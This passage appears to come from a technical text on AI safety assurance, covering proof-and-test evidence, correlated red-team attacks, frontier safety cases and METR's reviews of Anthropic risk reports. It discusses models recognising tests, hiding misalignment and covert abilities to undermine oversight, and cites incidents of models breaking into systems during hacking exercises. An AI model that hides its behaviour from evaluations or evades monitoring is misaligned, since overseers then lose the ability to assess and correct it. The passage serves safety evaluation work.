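In a second example, a drone flying along a wall, proofs and assumptions cover 53 percent of the scenes. With eight hours of simulation, this coverage raised the guaranteed success rate from 99.61 to 99.81 percent. That is about the gain expected when only the other 47 percent of scenes need testing, since 47 percent of the original 0.39-point shortfall is 0.18 points and the remaining shortfall is 0.19.

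For the emergency brake, the guarantee rose from 91.55 to 94.59 percent in the same time. The combined method also gave a better result after 15 minutes than ordinary testing did after eight hours. Skipping tests cannot alone explain that difference, because leaving out 35 percent of the scenes is equivalent to running only about one and a half times as many tests. The two methods may therefore be bounding different failure rates, for example because the simulated sensors sometimes violate the guarantees that the proof assumes.

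### Is the evidence independent?

ScenicProver assumes that all its evidence is independent and multiplies the confidences. For the emergency brake, two pieces of evidence with 99.9 percent confidence each give 99.8 percent overall. The result barely depends on this assumption. However the errors are related, the chance that at least one of the two bounds is wrong is at most 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 percent, so the overall confidence is at least 99.8 percent. In general, confidences c₁ and c₂ guarantee a joint confidence of at least c₁ + c₂ − 1, which is only (1 − c₁)(1 − c₂) less than their product.

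Doubts that the calculation leaves out are more serious. The overall figure of 99.8 percent assumes that the sensor guarantees hold. If the radar is less accurate than its manufacturer promises, the proof fails in the 35 percent of scenes that nobody tested. The developer can then be worse off than if they had tested everywhere. Running a few tests on the supposedly proven scenes would guard against this. All the tests also depend on the same simulator, and Vin and colleagues claim soundness only for the simulated system.

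### Attacks that miss the same cases

Teams often run several attacks, but they can multiply the miss rates only if the attacks miss unsafe cases independently. Suppose a case has a 90 percent chance of being safe and each attack detects 80 percent of unsafe cases. One failed attack raises the probability that the case is safe to 97.8 percent. If the misses are independent, two attacks together miss only 4 percent of unsafe cases, and a second failed attack raises the probability to 99.6 percent. If both attacks miss the same 20 percent, the second adds no information and the probability stays at 97.8 percent.

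Attacks can overlap like this even when they share no code or random numbers. In the earlier example with 100 easy and 50 hard violations, the first attack missed a third of the 150. Suppose a second attack has the same chance of finding each violation, 95 percent for easy ones and 10 percent for hard ones, and succeeds or fails on each independently of the first. It misses about 41 of the 50 violations that remain, because most of them are hard. If the two attacks' misses were independent across all 150 violations, it would miss only a third of the 50, or about 17.

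*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) describes the same effect in safety systems with two separately developed programs. Some situations are harder to handle than others, so when one program fails, the other is more likely to fail too. The probability that both fail is the product of their failure rates, plus a covariance that measures how much the same situations are hard for both. For the two attacks, the product of the miss rates is 0.11 and the covariance is 0.16, so together they miss 27 percent of the violations, rather than the 11 percent they would miss if their failures were independent.

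Comparing the two lists of violations may not reveal the problem. Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching two samples and counting how many animals appear in both. In the example, each attack finds 100 violations, and both find about 91 of the same ones. The biologists' formula gives a total of 100 × 100/91, or about 110. The attacks have found about 109 between them, so by this estimate only one is left, when there are really 41. A large overlap can mean that few violations remain or that both attacks have the same weakness.

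An attack with a lower detection rate can be more useful if it misses different violations from the first attack. Suppose a third attack finds 60 percent of the hard violations and 10 percent of the easy ones. Its overall detection rate is 27 percent, compared with 67 percent for the second attack. But it would find about 27 of the 50 violations the first attack missed, while the second would find only nine.

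### A proof and a test with the same wrong specification

A proof and a test can both depend on the same idea of what the system should do. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, studied an argument with two parts, or "legs", for the claim that a safety system fails on no more than one in 1,000 demands. One leg is a proof that the system meets its specification. The other is a run of 4,602 tests without a failure, judged by an *oracle*, the procedure that decides whether each test result is correct. The specification and the oracle may each be wrong. Littlewood and Wright make the worst-case assumption that every system passes a proof against a wrong specification and that a wrong oracle never reports a failure.

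For one set of beliefs, the claim has a 12 percent chance of being false given the proof alone, and the same chance given the tests alone. Given both, the chance falls to 4.5 percent, so adding the second kind of evidence removes almost two thirds of the doubt. Multiplying the two 12 percent figures would have given 1.4 percent, which is far too low.

A second set of beliefs shows how much depends on whether the two errors occur together. Under these beliefs, 800 of 1,000 systems have a correct specification and 200 have a wrong one. Of the 800, 400 are perfect and pass the proof, while the rest are flawed and fail it. All 200 systems with a wrong specification pass, although only 40 of them are perfect. Of the 160 flawed ones, about 59 fail on more than one in 1,000 demands.

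If the oracle is also wrong for these 200 systems, the tests remove none of them. The 59 dangerous systems are then among 600 that pass everything, so the doubt is 9.8 percent. If the oracle is right, the tests expose almost every dangerous system, and the doubt falls to 0.02 percent. The doubt differs by a factor of more than 400, even though the proof and the number of tests are the same in both calculations.

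Adding a successful proof to clean tests can even lower confidence. In one example from Littlewood and Wright, clean tests alone give 99.96 percent confidence in the claim, and a successful proof alone raises confidence from 80 to 97 percent. With both, confidence is only 96.7 percent. Fewer than 1 percent of the systems in this example are perfect, so a successful proof is unlikely if the specification is right but certain if it is wrong. A successful proof therefore makes it more likely that the specification is wrong. That in turn makes it more likely that the oracle is wrong, so the clean tests become weaker evidence. A certificate from a verifier that rarely succeeds is weak evidence for much the same reason. Littlewood and Wright chose the numbers to produce such an effect and do not say that real experts would hold these beliefs.

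For neural networks, a verifier and a gradient attack usually take both the input set C and the safety score s from the same specification. If C allows the camera to move by only a hundredth of a millimetre, neither will find a failure that requires a larger movement. Red teamers can, because they are free to try inputs outside C. Red teaming may therefore be the better second leg of a safety argument, even though it may find fewer violations inside C than a gradient attack.

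### A simple backup that may be perfect

Multiplication is easier to justify when a system has a simple backup that may be free of faults. Littlewood and Rushby developed this idea from the protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain. The main protection system has about 100,000 lines of code and is too complex for anyone to claim that it never fails. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler. Either system can shut down the reactor.

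Let A be the complex system, which fails on a share p_A of demands, and let p_B be the probability that the backup, B, has any fault that could cause a dangerous failure. If B is perfect, the reactor always shuts down. If B is imperfect, Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst, that it fails whenever A does. The chance of a failure on a given demand is then at most

p_A × p_B.

Two ordinary failure rates could not be multiplied like this, because a demand that is hard for A may be hard for B too. But perfection is a property of B as a whole, so once p_A and p_B are known, A's failure on one demand does not make B more likely to contain a fault.

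In practice, nobody knows p_A and p_B exactly, and the same discovery may change an assessor's estimates of both. For example, a failure of A might reveal that the engineers misunderstood the requirements for the whole plant. Littlewood and Rushby set aside a probability C for such common causes and assume that the system always fails if one exists. The bound becomes approximately

C + P_A × P_B,

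where P_A and P_B are the assessor's estimates. They suggest 10⁻⁵ as a cautious value for C. With P_A at one in 1,000 and P_B at one in 100, the total is 2 × 10⁻⁵. Cutting P_B tenfold, to one in 1,000, reduces the total only to 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, because most of what remains is C.

The product also requires a second system that can step in. A proof and a test of the same network provide two kinds of evidence but no backup, so the formula does not apply to them. It better suits a learned controller with a small, separately verified monitor that can stop it. Even then, a proof supports a low P_B only if the monitor's specification covers every dangerous failure.

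### When more clean tests reduce confidence

Tests can also depend on one another. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a model with two unknowns: x, the chance of failure on any one demand, and λ, the chance that one failure is followed by another. If the tests are independent, λ equals x and the probability of n clean tests is (1 − x)ⁿ, which falls towards zero as n grows. If λ is 1, every test has the same result as the first, so the probability of a clean run is 1 − x, however long the run is. A system that fails on slightly more than one demand in 10,000 would then pass a million tests in a row more than 99.9 percent of the time.

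An assessor rarely knows how likely each combination of x and λ is. Salako and Zhao therefore use conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues introduced in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011). The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, and the method calculates the lowest confidence in the claim consistent with those beliefs.

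In their examples, the assessor sees a 5 percent chance that the tests are positively correlated. As the number of clean tests grows, confidence rises, peaks and then falls towards zero. If the tests are independent, even a good system with a small failure rate is unlikely to produce a very long clean run. Such a run is still quite likely if something makes every test pass, such as unusually easy tests or an oracle that overlooks failures. In the worst case consistent with the assessor's beliefs, this happens only with systems that are not reliable enough.

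This result does not mean that clean tests are generally bad news, because it assumes the worst about the 5 percent. It also depends on the assessor giving no weight to the possibility that the system never fails. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), Salako and Zhao give that possibility a probability θ. Confidence then levels off at

θ / (θ + (1 − b)φ),

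where b is the highest acceptable failure rate and φ is the probability of positive correlation. With θ = 0.7, φ = 0.05 and b = 0.0001, the limit is 93.3 percent. Further tests cannot raise it, but a proof could by increasing θ, and an independent check of the oracle could by reducing φ.

The limit has the same form as the formula for a failed attack. In both, the remaining doubt comes from unsafe systems that would pass anyway. A language model that recognises tests and behaves well in all of them is one such system, so a developer who cannot rule this out should not expect more tests of the same kind to settle whether the model is safe.

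Salako and Zhao find that for driverless cars, which nobody expects to be perfect, isolated failures among many successes can eventually give more confidence than no failures at all. The failures are evidence that the tests are not all bound to give the same result, so the successes count for more. Testers can get some of the same reassurance by planting known failures and confirming that the attack and the judge detect them.

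### Weighing evidence in Assurance 2.0

The calculations so far require probabilities that a developer may not have. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) proposes a way to build safety cases that keeps the underlying logic but mostly avoids the numbers. Its main rule is that evidence must help to distinguish a claim from its opposite. A claim can be very probable after a test simply because it was very probable before. In the example above, a failed attack with a detection rate of 10 percent raises the probability of safety only from 90 to 91 percent.

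The codebreaker I. J. Good measured the weight of evidence by the logarithm of the likelihood ratio from the section on red teaming. Here, that ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Kemeny and Oppenheim's measure divides the difference between these two probabilities by their sum. The result is positive for evidence that supports the claim, zero for evidence that makes no difference and negative for evidence against it. The table applies both measures to the evidence in this section, starting from a 90 percent probability of safety. Verifier 1 certifies 60 percent of safe cases, verifier 2 certifies 5 percent, and each wrongly certifies 1 percent of unsafe cases.

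| Evidence | Chance if safe | Chance if unsafe | Ratio | Kemeny–Oppenheim | Probability of safety afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate from verifier 1 | 0.60 | 0.01 | 60 | 0.97 | 99.8% |
| Certificate from verifier 2 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 5 | 0.67 | 97.8% |
| Failed attack, d = 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 | 5 | 0.67 | 97.8% |
| Failed attack, d = 0.1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.05 | 90.9% |
| "Unknown" from verifier 1 | 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.40 | −0.42 | 78.4% |

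An "unknown" from verifier 1 counts against safety, because this verifier usually succeeds when a case is safe. An "unknown" from verifier 2 would make almost no difference, because it returns "unknown" on nearly every case. We can multiply the ratios for separate pieces of evidence only if the results are independent once we know whether the case is safe. Results from attacks that share a weakness don't meet this condition.

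Bloomfield and Rushby recommend judging these chances informally, as low, medium or high. They give the example of a test oracle that engineers had checked against the previous version of a system. If the requirements have since changed, the old check provides no evidence about the changed requirements, and engineers can conclude this without precise probabilities.

In Assurance 2.0, each step of the argument should also be deductive, so that the conclusion must be true if the supporting claims are. If a gap remains, the author has to close it with a further claim, such as "these are the only ways the test procedure can go wrong", and find evidence for that too. Reviewers then look for *defeaters*, which are reasons why the evidence may be inadequate or the claim false. One example is a wrong specification shared by a proof and a test. ScenicProver's arithmetic cannot detect this error, but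 a reviewer who has to examine the claim "the specification is correct" at least has a chance to notice it.

This approach can let small doubts accumulate unnoticed, because it treats a claim as established once the evidence for it is strong enough. If an argument rests on 50 claims and each has a 1 percent chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 50 percent. Adding up the doubts is a simple check, even when the individual numbers are rough. In a later report, Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) argue that no single measurement can express the confidence in a safety case. They recommend looking separately at the support for the case, the search for reasons against it and the doubts that remain.

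For the classifier with 1,000 cases, the claim that between 100 and 400 are unsafe follows from the counts if the verifier is sound and the counterexamples are genuine. The claim that about 125 are unsafe also depends on the attack detecting 80 percent of violations in cases like these. A reviewer should examine that rate first, because if it is 40 percent, the estimate doubles to 250.

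## Safety cases for advanced AI systems

The team in the previous section could count its safe and unsafe cases because each one had a written specification. Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, have to argue for safety without a list of specified cases. Around 2024, researchers began to adapt the safety case from older industries to these models. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) describes four arguments a developer could make: the model cannot cause a catastrophe, outside controls would stop it from causing one, people can trust it even though it could cause one, or credible AI advisers judge it safe.

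Anthropic's risk reports are among the most detailed published attempts at a safety case. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk that misaligned models would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the company's models as of 15 July, including Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased system called Model 2. In it, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from very low to low.

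### What the claims assert

A developer can claim that something never happens, that it happens rarely or does little harm, or that the model could not do it even if it tried. The table gives a universal claim from a published template for safety cases, then four claims from the August report. "Covert capabilities" are abilities that would let a model deliberately undermine the company's oversight. "Pervasive" misalignment would affect the model's behaviour in a wide range of situations.

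| Claim | Kind | Certificate | Violation | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack | Universal | A proof covering every prompt and tool the model might receive | One such attack | Every attempt to produce an attack fails |
| Known misalignment causes little expected harm | Statistical | A proven limit on how often it occurs and how much harm it does | Enough harm to exceed the limit | Little harm so far, in a sample that may not resemble future use |
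| Strong covert capabilities are unlikely | Inability | A proof that no prompt or setting brings them out | One demonstration | The model fails the tests, but may not have tried |
| Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Universal, with a degree of belief | A proof that behaviour stays within stated limits | Severe misbehaviour in many kinds of situation | Audits find none |
| The threat modelling is sufficient | Universal | A proof that the list of threats is complete | One serious threat missing from the list | Nobody has thought of another |

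Anthropic supports its claims with experiments, audits and experience of earlier models. By the table's standard, all four claims are therefore unknown, though the company has judged them favourably.

Some of these claims are not statistical, even though they use the word "unlikely". A given model either has severe pervasive misalignment or does not, so "very unlikely" describes how confident Anthropic is that it does not. Running the model a million times would measure how often it misbehaves under test conditions, but not that confidence.

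The claim about covert capabilities matters most, because several of the others depend on it. Anthropic treats the absence of observed misalignment as evidence that there is little misalignment, which is reasonable only if the models could not have hidden it. The company lists this as a limitation, along with the possibility that models recognise tests more often than it believes. If models are better at hiding than Anthropic thinks, several claims lose their support at once, so a reviewer should not treat them as independent evidence.

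The August report also contains Claude's review of the risk assessment. Such a review can catch mistakes in the reasoning, but it adds little assurance against hidden misalignment, because a misaligned model could write a favourable review too.

Anthropic's earlier *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 relied more directly on inability. One of its main claims is that the model could not undermine the company's alignment assessment, partly because it was unreliable on complex tasks. This argument weakens as models become more reliable. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed the report and disagreed mainly about how sensitive the alignment assessment was, given that the model might recognise tests.

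### A conclusion accepted without a certificate

METR also reviewed the August report's section on misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, tentatively agreed that the risk was low. Their main reason was the models' limited capabilities, rather than safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

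That last doubt makes the reassuring audit results weak evidence, so the conclusion depends mostly on the claim that the models were unable to cause a catastrophe. That claim may well be true, but nobody has proved it either.

An inability argument that holds for one model may also fail for a more capable one. If Anthropic trained a more capable model in the same way and with the same safeguards, METR's main reason for accepting the July models would not carry over to it, even if every audit gave the same result. Anthropic would need new evidence that the model still lacked the necessary abilities, or much better evidence about its alignment.

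After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, Jurkovic and colleagues thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reader with only the public version would therefore have been too confident in the monitoring.

The review was fairly light. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could check its argument but not rerun the tests behind it. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions during the process.

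METR had reached a similar verdict on a different risk in May. Anthropic had argued in a February 2026 report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, automating research and development. METR (2026) agreed with this conclusion but considered the report's evidence inadequate, and would probably have disagreed if it had relied on that evidence alone. One weakness was a survey about how people at Anthropic used the model, which METR criticised for its small sample, coarse answer options and question framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", recording an unknown as a result.

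METR accepted the conclusion because of evidence that appeared after the model's release. METR's own evaluations indicated that the model could not do research and development in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated one. The absence of reports is equivalent to a search that found nothing and has no measured detection rate. It is still some evidence, because many people were using the model and automating a whole field would be hard to overlook. It would be much weaker evidence about an ability that a company used only internally.

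For the August report, METR had extensive access to non-public data on this second risk. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, so greater access did not settle every question. A safety case should assess the risk claim and the threshold claim separately, because crossing a warning threshold may call for action even when the present risk is low.

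Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that discussion of outside auditors is ahead of the science. Companies do not usually make standardised claims about risk that outsiders could clearly confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. If a claim is too vague for anything to count as violating it, an auditor can comment on the reasoning but cannot check the claim. The claim "threat modelling is sufficient" becomes much easier to check if the developer adds, for example, that a threat counts as missing when reviewers rate it as more likely than any threat already on the list.

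### Objections from safety engineers

Engineers who write safety cases for aircraft and power stations have criticised the versions written for AI. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object most strongly that AI safety cases start at the end of development. In those industries, a safety case begins with the design and continues until the system goes out of use. Engineers identify hazards, change the design to reduce them and record why each change should work. Most of the AI cases the paper reviews focus instead on the decision to deploy a finished model, so the model counts as safe because its developer cannot find anything wrong with it.

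Such a developer is treating a failed search for counterexamples as a certificate of safety. Feakins and colleagues compare this with aircraft safety. Engineers test how engines cope with bird strikes, but an aircraft is fit to fly because of decisions made throughout its design, not because the test aircraft didn't crash. For a language model, the equivalent decisions might include removing material about weapons from the training data, or avoiding a design that makes the model's reasoning harder to read.

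They also object to drawing a conclusion directly from evidence, without an argument connecting the two. The claim about cyberattacks in the first row of the table comes from a template that does this. If the evidence is that a model failed 50 hacking exercises, the argument would have to show that those exercises cover the attacks that matter, that the model was trying, and that better tools would not have changed the result. Writing down those three claims makes it much easier to see which ones have no evidence.

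A third concern is "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision already made. Feakins and colleagues do not accuse the AI researchers of aiming for this, and they acknowledge the rigour of the evaluations. They also note a related criticism from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who thinks that writing safety cases harms people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues see collecting evidence about risks throughout development as the purpose of a safety case.

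Records of careful development are weaker evidence for a language model than for an aircraft engine. An engineer can calculate how thickening a fan blade changes the force it can withstand, but nobody can calculate how a change in training data will alter a model's behaviour in every situation. Such records are still useful for the parts that people design. The misconfiguration that gave Claude models access to the internet during hacking exercises was an ordinary engineering failure, and a hazard analysis of the test environment might have revealed it before any model ran.

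### Objections to a sample case

In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) wrote a trial safety case for an invented company, RobotCorp, using Assurance 2.0, the method described in the previous section. They looked for objections as well as support. RobotCorp makes robots that work alongside people and wants an AI coding agent to write software for its products, but the agent might secretly work against the company.

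Three of the objections, all about timing, challenge the claim that RobotCorp could take the agent out of service before it did serious harm. The agent might cause harm after someone detects a problem but before the company responds. Its abilities might grow during the period the case is supposed to cover. And switching off the agent would not stop code already running in robots the company has sold. This last objection would hold even if the company could detect a problem and stop the agent instantly, so it needs a separate answer, such as a way to recall or update the robots.

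A safety case also needs to explain how its numerical targets were derived. Suppose a case requires the agent to introduce a dangerous flaw in fewer than one in 100,000 code changes. If RobotCorp makes 50,000 changes a year, this permits up to one such flaw every two years on average. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many flaws later checks would catch, how many robots would receive the code and how badly a robot could injure someone. A case that gives only the target leaves out these judgements, so passing the test shows that the agent met the target but not that the target was strict enough.

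Barrett and colleagues also want decision-makers to show that they understand the safety case, list what they do not understand, and say whether it matters. They worry that AI-written documents can look coherent even when no person understands the system behind them. They devised tests of decision-makers' understanding but have not yet tried them on real decision-makers. RobotCorp would also need a safety case for the underlying model from the company that built it. Barrett and colleagues report that frontier developers do not currently provide these to customers.

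### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) want to base safety cases on proofs instead. The approach they describe in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that, according to the world model, the AI system meets the specification.

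A proof could cover rare failures that tests would miss, including failures in a system that behaves well only when it recognises a test. If an AI system wrote the proof, people could check it with a separate proof checker instead of having to trust that system.

The world model is the new element, since the specifications in earlier sections mostly limited a network's outputs, not what happens afterwards. As an invented example, suppose the world model for an insulin pump is that each unit of insulin lowers a patient's blood sugar by 1 to 3 points, and the level must never fall below 4. If the reading is g, the pump gives at most (g − 4)/3 units. The level then falls by at most g − 4, so it stays at 4 or above. For a reading of 10, the pump gives 2 units and the level falls to between 4 and 8.

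The proof is correct, but a patient who has just exercised may be more sensitive to insulin. If each unit lowers the level by 4 points, the same 2 units take it from 10 to 2, which is dangerous. An ordinary patient's level can also fall to 2 if a faulty sensor reads 10 when the true level is 8.

Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) makes a general version of this objection. Physics, chemistry and biology have no complete sets of rules for a proof to use, and nobody can measure the starting conditions accurately enough for many of the guarantees people want. Dickson expects proofs to cover only rough approximations of the real world, and does not expect more advanced AI to change that soon.

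Großmann adds that a world model may need facts that nobody knows yet. In one of his examples, an AI system helps a drug company improve how two proteins bind. The work is harmless as far as anyone knows at the time, but later a new disease appears that depends on a very similar interaction, and the same knowledge becomes useful for making a weapon. No specification written beforehand could have referred to that disease.

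The specification raises its own problems, which Großmann divides into deciding what a system should aim for, finding out what people want and keeping up as their wishes change. AI systems may cause some of those changes. If people become used to AI agents making decisions for them, a specification from five years earlier might forbid things they now accept or permit things they have come to regret. Großmann finds the proposal to choose principles through a fair process more plausible than a single list of correct values, but thinks it moves the difficulty to defining a fair process.

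Dalrymple and colleagues allow for uncertainty about the world. Their guarantees can be limits on the probability of harm, and a world model can include its own uncertainty. In the insulin example, the designer could assume that a unit lowers blood sugar by up to 6 points, and so halve every dose. The sensitive patient's blood sugar would then fall only from 10 to 6. But a patient whose blood sugar drops 1 point per unit would only reach 9, and might need more insulin than the pump allows. A cautious world model resembles a relaxation, and too much caution can make the system useless.

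The designer can also limit the task. A proof about an insulin pump has to model blood sugar but not society. Großmann accepts that developers can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions, so the two sides largely agree here. Tests also depend on assumptions about the world. A clinical trial that included no patients who exercise would miss the same danger, and in a proof the assumption is at least written down where a doctor can question it.

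These replies work well for a pump or a power grid, but much less well for an agent with internet access, because nobody has a usable model of everything the agent could affect. Better automated provers would make it easier to find a proof once someone has written the world model and the specification, but writing those is the harder part for a general-purpose agent.

The British research agency ARIA set up Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme, to develop this approach. In late 2026, published proofs about large models were still far from the programme's aim, because those for language models covered single prompts with short responses or small changes inside a network. The claims in Anthropic's August report do not rest on a proof of this kind.

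The 2026 statement of research priorities from an international meeting in Singapore, mentioned in the section on red teaming, uses "verification" more broadly, to mean assessing whether a system works as specified. This includes red teaming groups of agents, but the statement treats defining the system's purpose as a separate task. When a developer says it has "verified" a model, readers should therefore ask whether it proved something about the model or attacked it without success. The statement also notes that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, which suggests that developers can reduce some risks considerably without waiting for proofs.

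### What to record for each unknown

Most important claims about a frontier model will remain unknown for now, so a safety case needs to show what each unknown consists of. Five entries for each are enough for a later reader to judge it.

A safety case should state the exact property checked, including the version of the system and the inputs considered. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether a later incident contradicts the case or falls outside it. The case should also state the method used and how much effort went into it. A verifier that stopped without an answer after ten seconds might succeed with an hour, while one that ran for a week probably needs a better method. The method also affects how much an "unknown" result should count against safety.

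The third entry is the remaining gap. For a formal specification, this is the distance between the lower bound the verifier could prove on the score and the lowest score anyone has found. For a claim about rates, it is the distance between the lower and upper limits. For a claim about a model's aims, it may be a list of situations that nobody has tested. The fourth entry gives the attacks tried and their detection rates on comparable systems known to be unsafe. Any unmeasured rate should be marked as such, because readers otherwise tend to treat a long list of failed attacks as strong evidence. The last entry gives the decision, the name of the person who made it, and the date or event that will reopen it.

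The table fills in such a record for two cases. One is an invented aircraft controller, and the other is Anthropic's search for further break-ins by its models, which the company describes in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

| Entry | Aircraft controller | Search for further break-ins |
|---|---|---|
| Property | The safety score is positive for every input in a stated box | No other transcript shows an incident of similar or worse severity |
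| Method and effort | Bound propagation, then one hour of branch and bound | A filter for signs of internet access on 481 million transcripts, then a review by Claude of the 9.2 million it flagged |
| Remaining gap | Lowest proven score −0.02, lowest score found 0.01, with 3 percent of the box undecided | Transcripts outside the search, and incidents that the filter or Claude failed to recognise |
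| Attacks and detection rate | A gradient attack that found 38 of 47 known violations in similar problems | The search found all four known incidents again |
| Decision | Switch to a simpler controller in the undecided 3 percent, and review after any retraining | Report four incidents and notify those affected |

The perfect detection rate in the last column comes from only four incidents. A search that detects 47 percent of incidents would find all four about 5 percent of the time, since 0.47⁴ is roughly 0.05. So even if the four are typical, the result shows with 95 percent confidence only that the detection rate is at least about 47 percent. These four incidents may also be easier to find than others, because Anthropic already knew what they looked like.

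The entry for the remaining gap would have been useful after Anthropic's first search. That search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It missed a fourth because it left out a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. A high detection rate within the 141,000 would not have revealed the omission. A record of how Anthropic had chosen the transcripts might have led someone to ask about the rest.

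### Refuse, restrict or accept

Once the record is complete, somebody has to decide what to do about the unknown. The developer can refuse to use the system, restrict its use or accept the risk. Let B be the benefit of full use, H the harm if the system turns out to be unsafe and u the probability that it is unsafe. Suppose restrictions keep a share k of the benefit and leave a share r of the harm. The expected values are

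accept: B − uH,

restrict: kB − urH,

refuse: 0.

For example, suppose the harm is 100 times the benefit, and restrictions keep 60 percent of the benefit and 10 percent of the harm. Accepting the risk is then best if u is below about 0.4 percent, restricting the system is best if u is between that and 6 percent, and refusing is best if u is higher. The table applies these thresholds to the evidence from the previous section, in which the system had a 90 percent chance of being safe before any tests.

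| Evidence | u | Accept | Restrict | Refuse | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate from a verifier that is usually successful and rarely wrong | 0.2% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 | Accept |
| Failed attack with a detection rate of 80 percent | 2.2% | −1.2 | 0.4 | 0 | Restrict |
| Failed attack with a detection rate of 10 percent | 9.1% | −8.1 | −0.3 | 0 | Refuse |

The two failed attacks would look identical in a report containing only "no violations found", but they lead to different decisions. A developer who does not know the detection rate cannot tell which row applies.

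The limits are much stricter when a catastrophe is possible. If the harm H is 100,000 times the benefit, even restricted use is worthwhile only if u is below 0.006 percent. Failed attacks are hardly ever enough evidence that u is so low, and the estimates of H and u are unreliable. Many people would then prefer a rule that does not depend on these estimates, such as refusing any use for which nobody can rule out irreversible harm.

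Rejecting every unknown would stop all frontier models, because none of them has a certificate for the claims that matter. It would also forbid many safe systems, since about 275 of the 300 undecided cases in the previous section were safe. But it would give developers a reason to improve their verifiers and build systems that are easier to check. Accepting every unknown would instead give them a reason to run weak attacks, which find fewer violations and so let them deploy more systems.

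Restricting a system is often the best compromise, and sometimes it removes the unknown altogether. The aircraft controller in the record has a proof for 97 percent of its input box. Instead of accepting the risk in the rest, the developer can change the specification so that a simpler, already verified controller takes over there. The learned controller then operates only where the proof applies. Nobody can divide the possible prompts to a language model in this way, so its developer has to restrict who uses it, which tools it has and what it can access. This reduces the possible harm, but the claim about the model's behaviour remains unknown.

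A developer that refuses to release a model may still use it internally. Anthropic was running Model 2 internally without a public release, and it considers its own use more likely to cause catastrophic harm than outside use. A decision about release alone would not cover this risk, so the model's developers would also need a rule for internal use and one for when during training the model first gets access to real systems.

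When a developer accepts a risk because a model is not capable enough to cause serious harm, the decision should stand only as long as that remains true. The record of the decision could list tasks that the model cannot yet complete and require a new decision as soon as it completes one of them. These tasks should be well below the dangerous level of capability, because tests can underestimate what a model can do and new safeguards take time to put in place.
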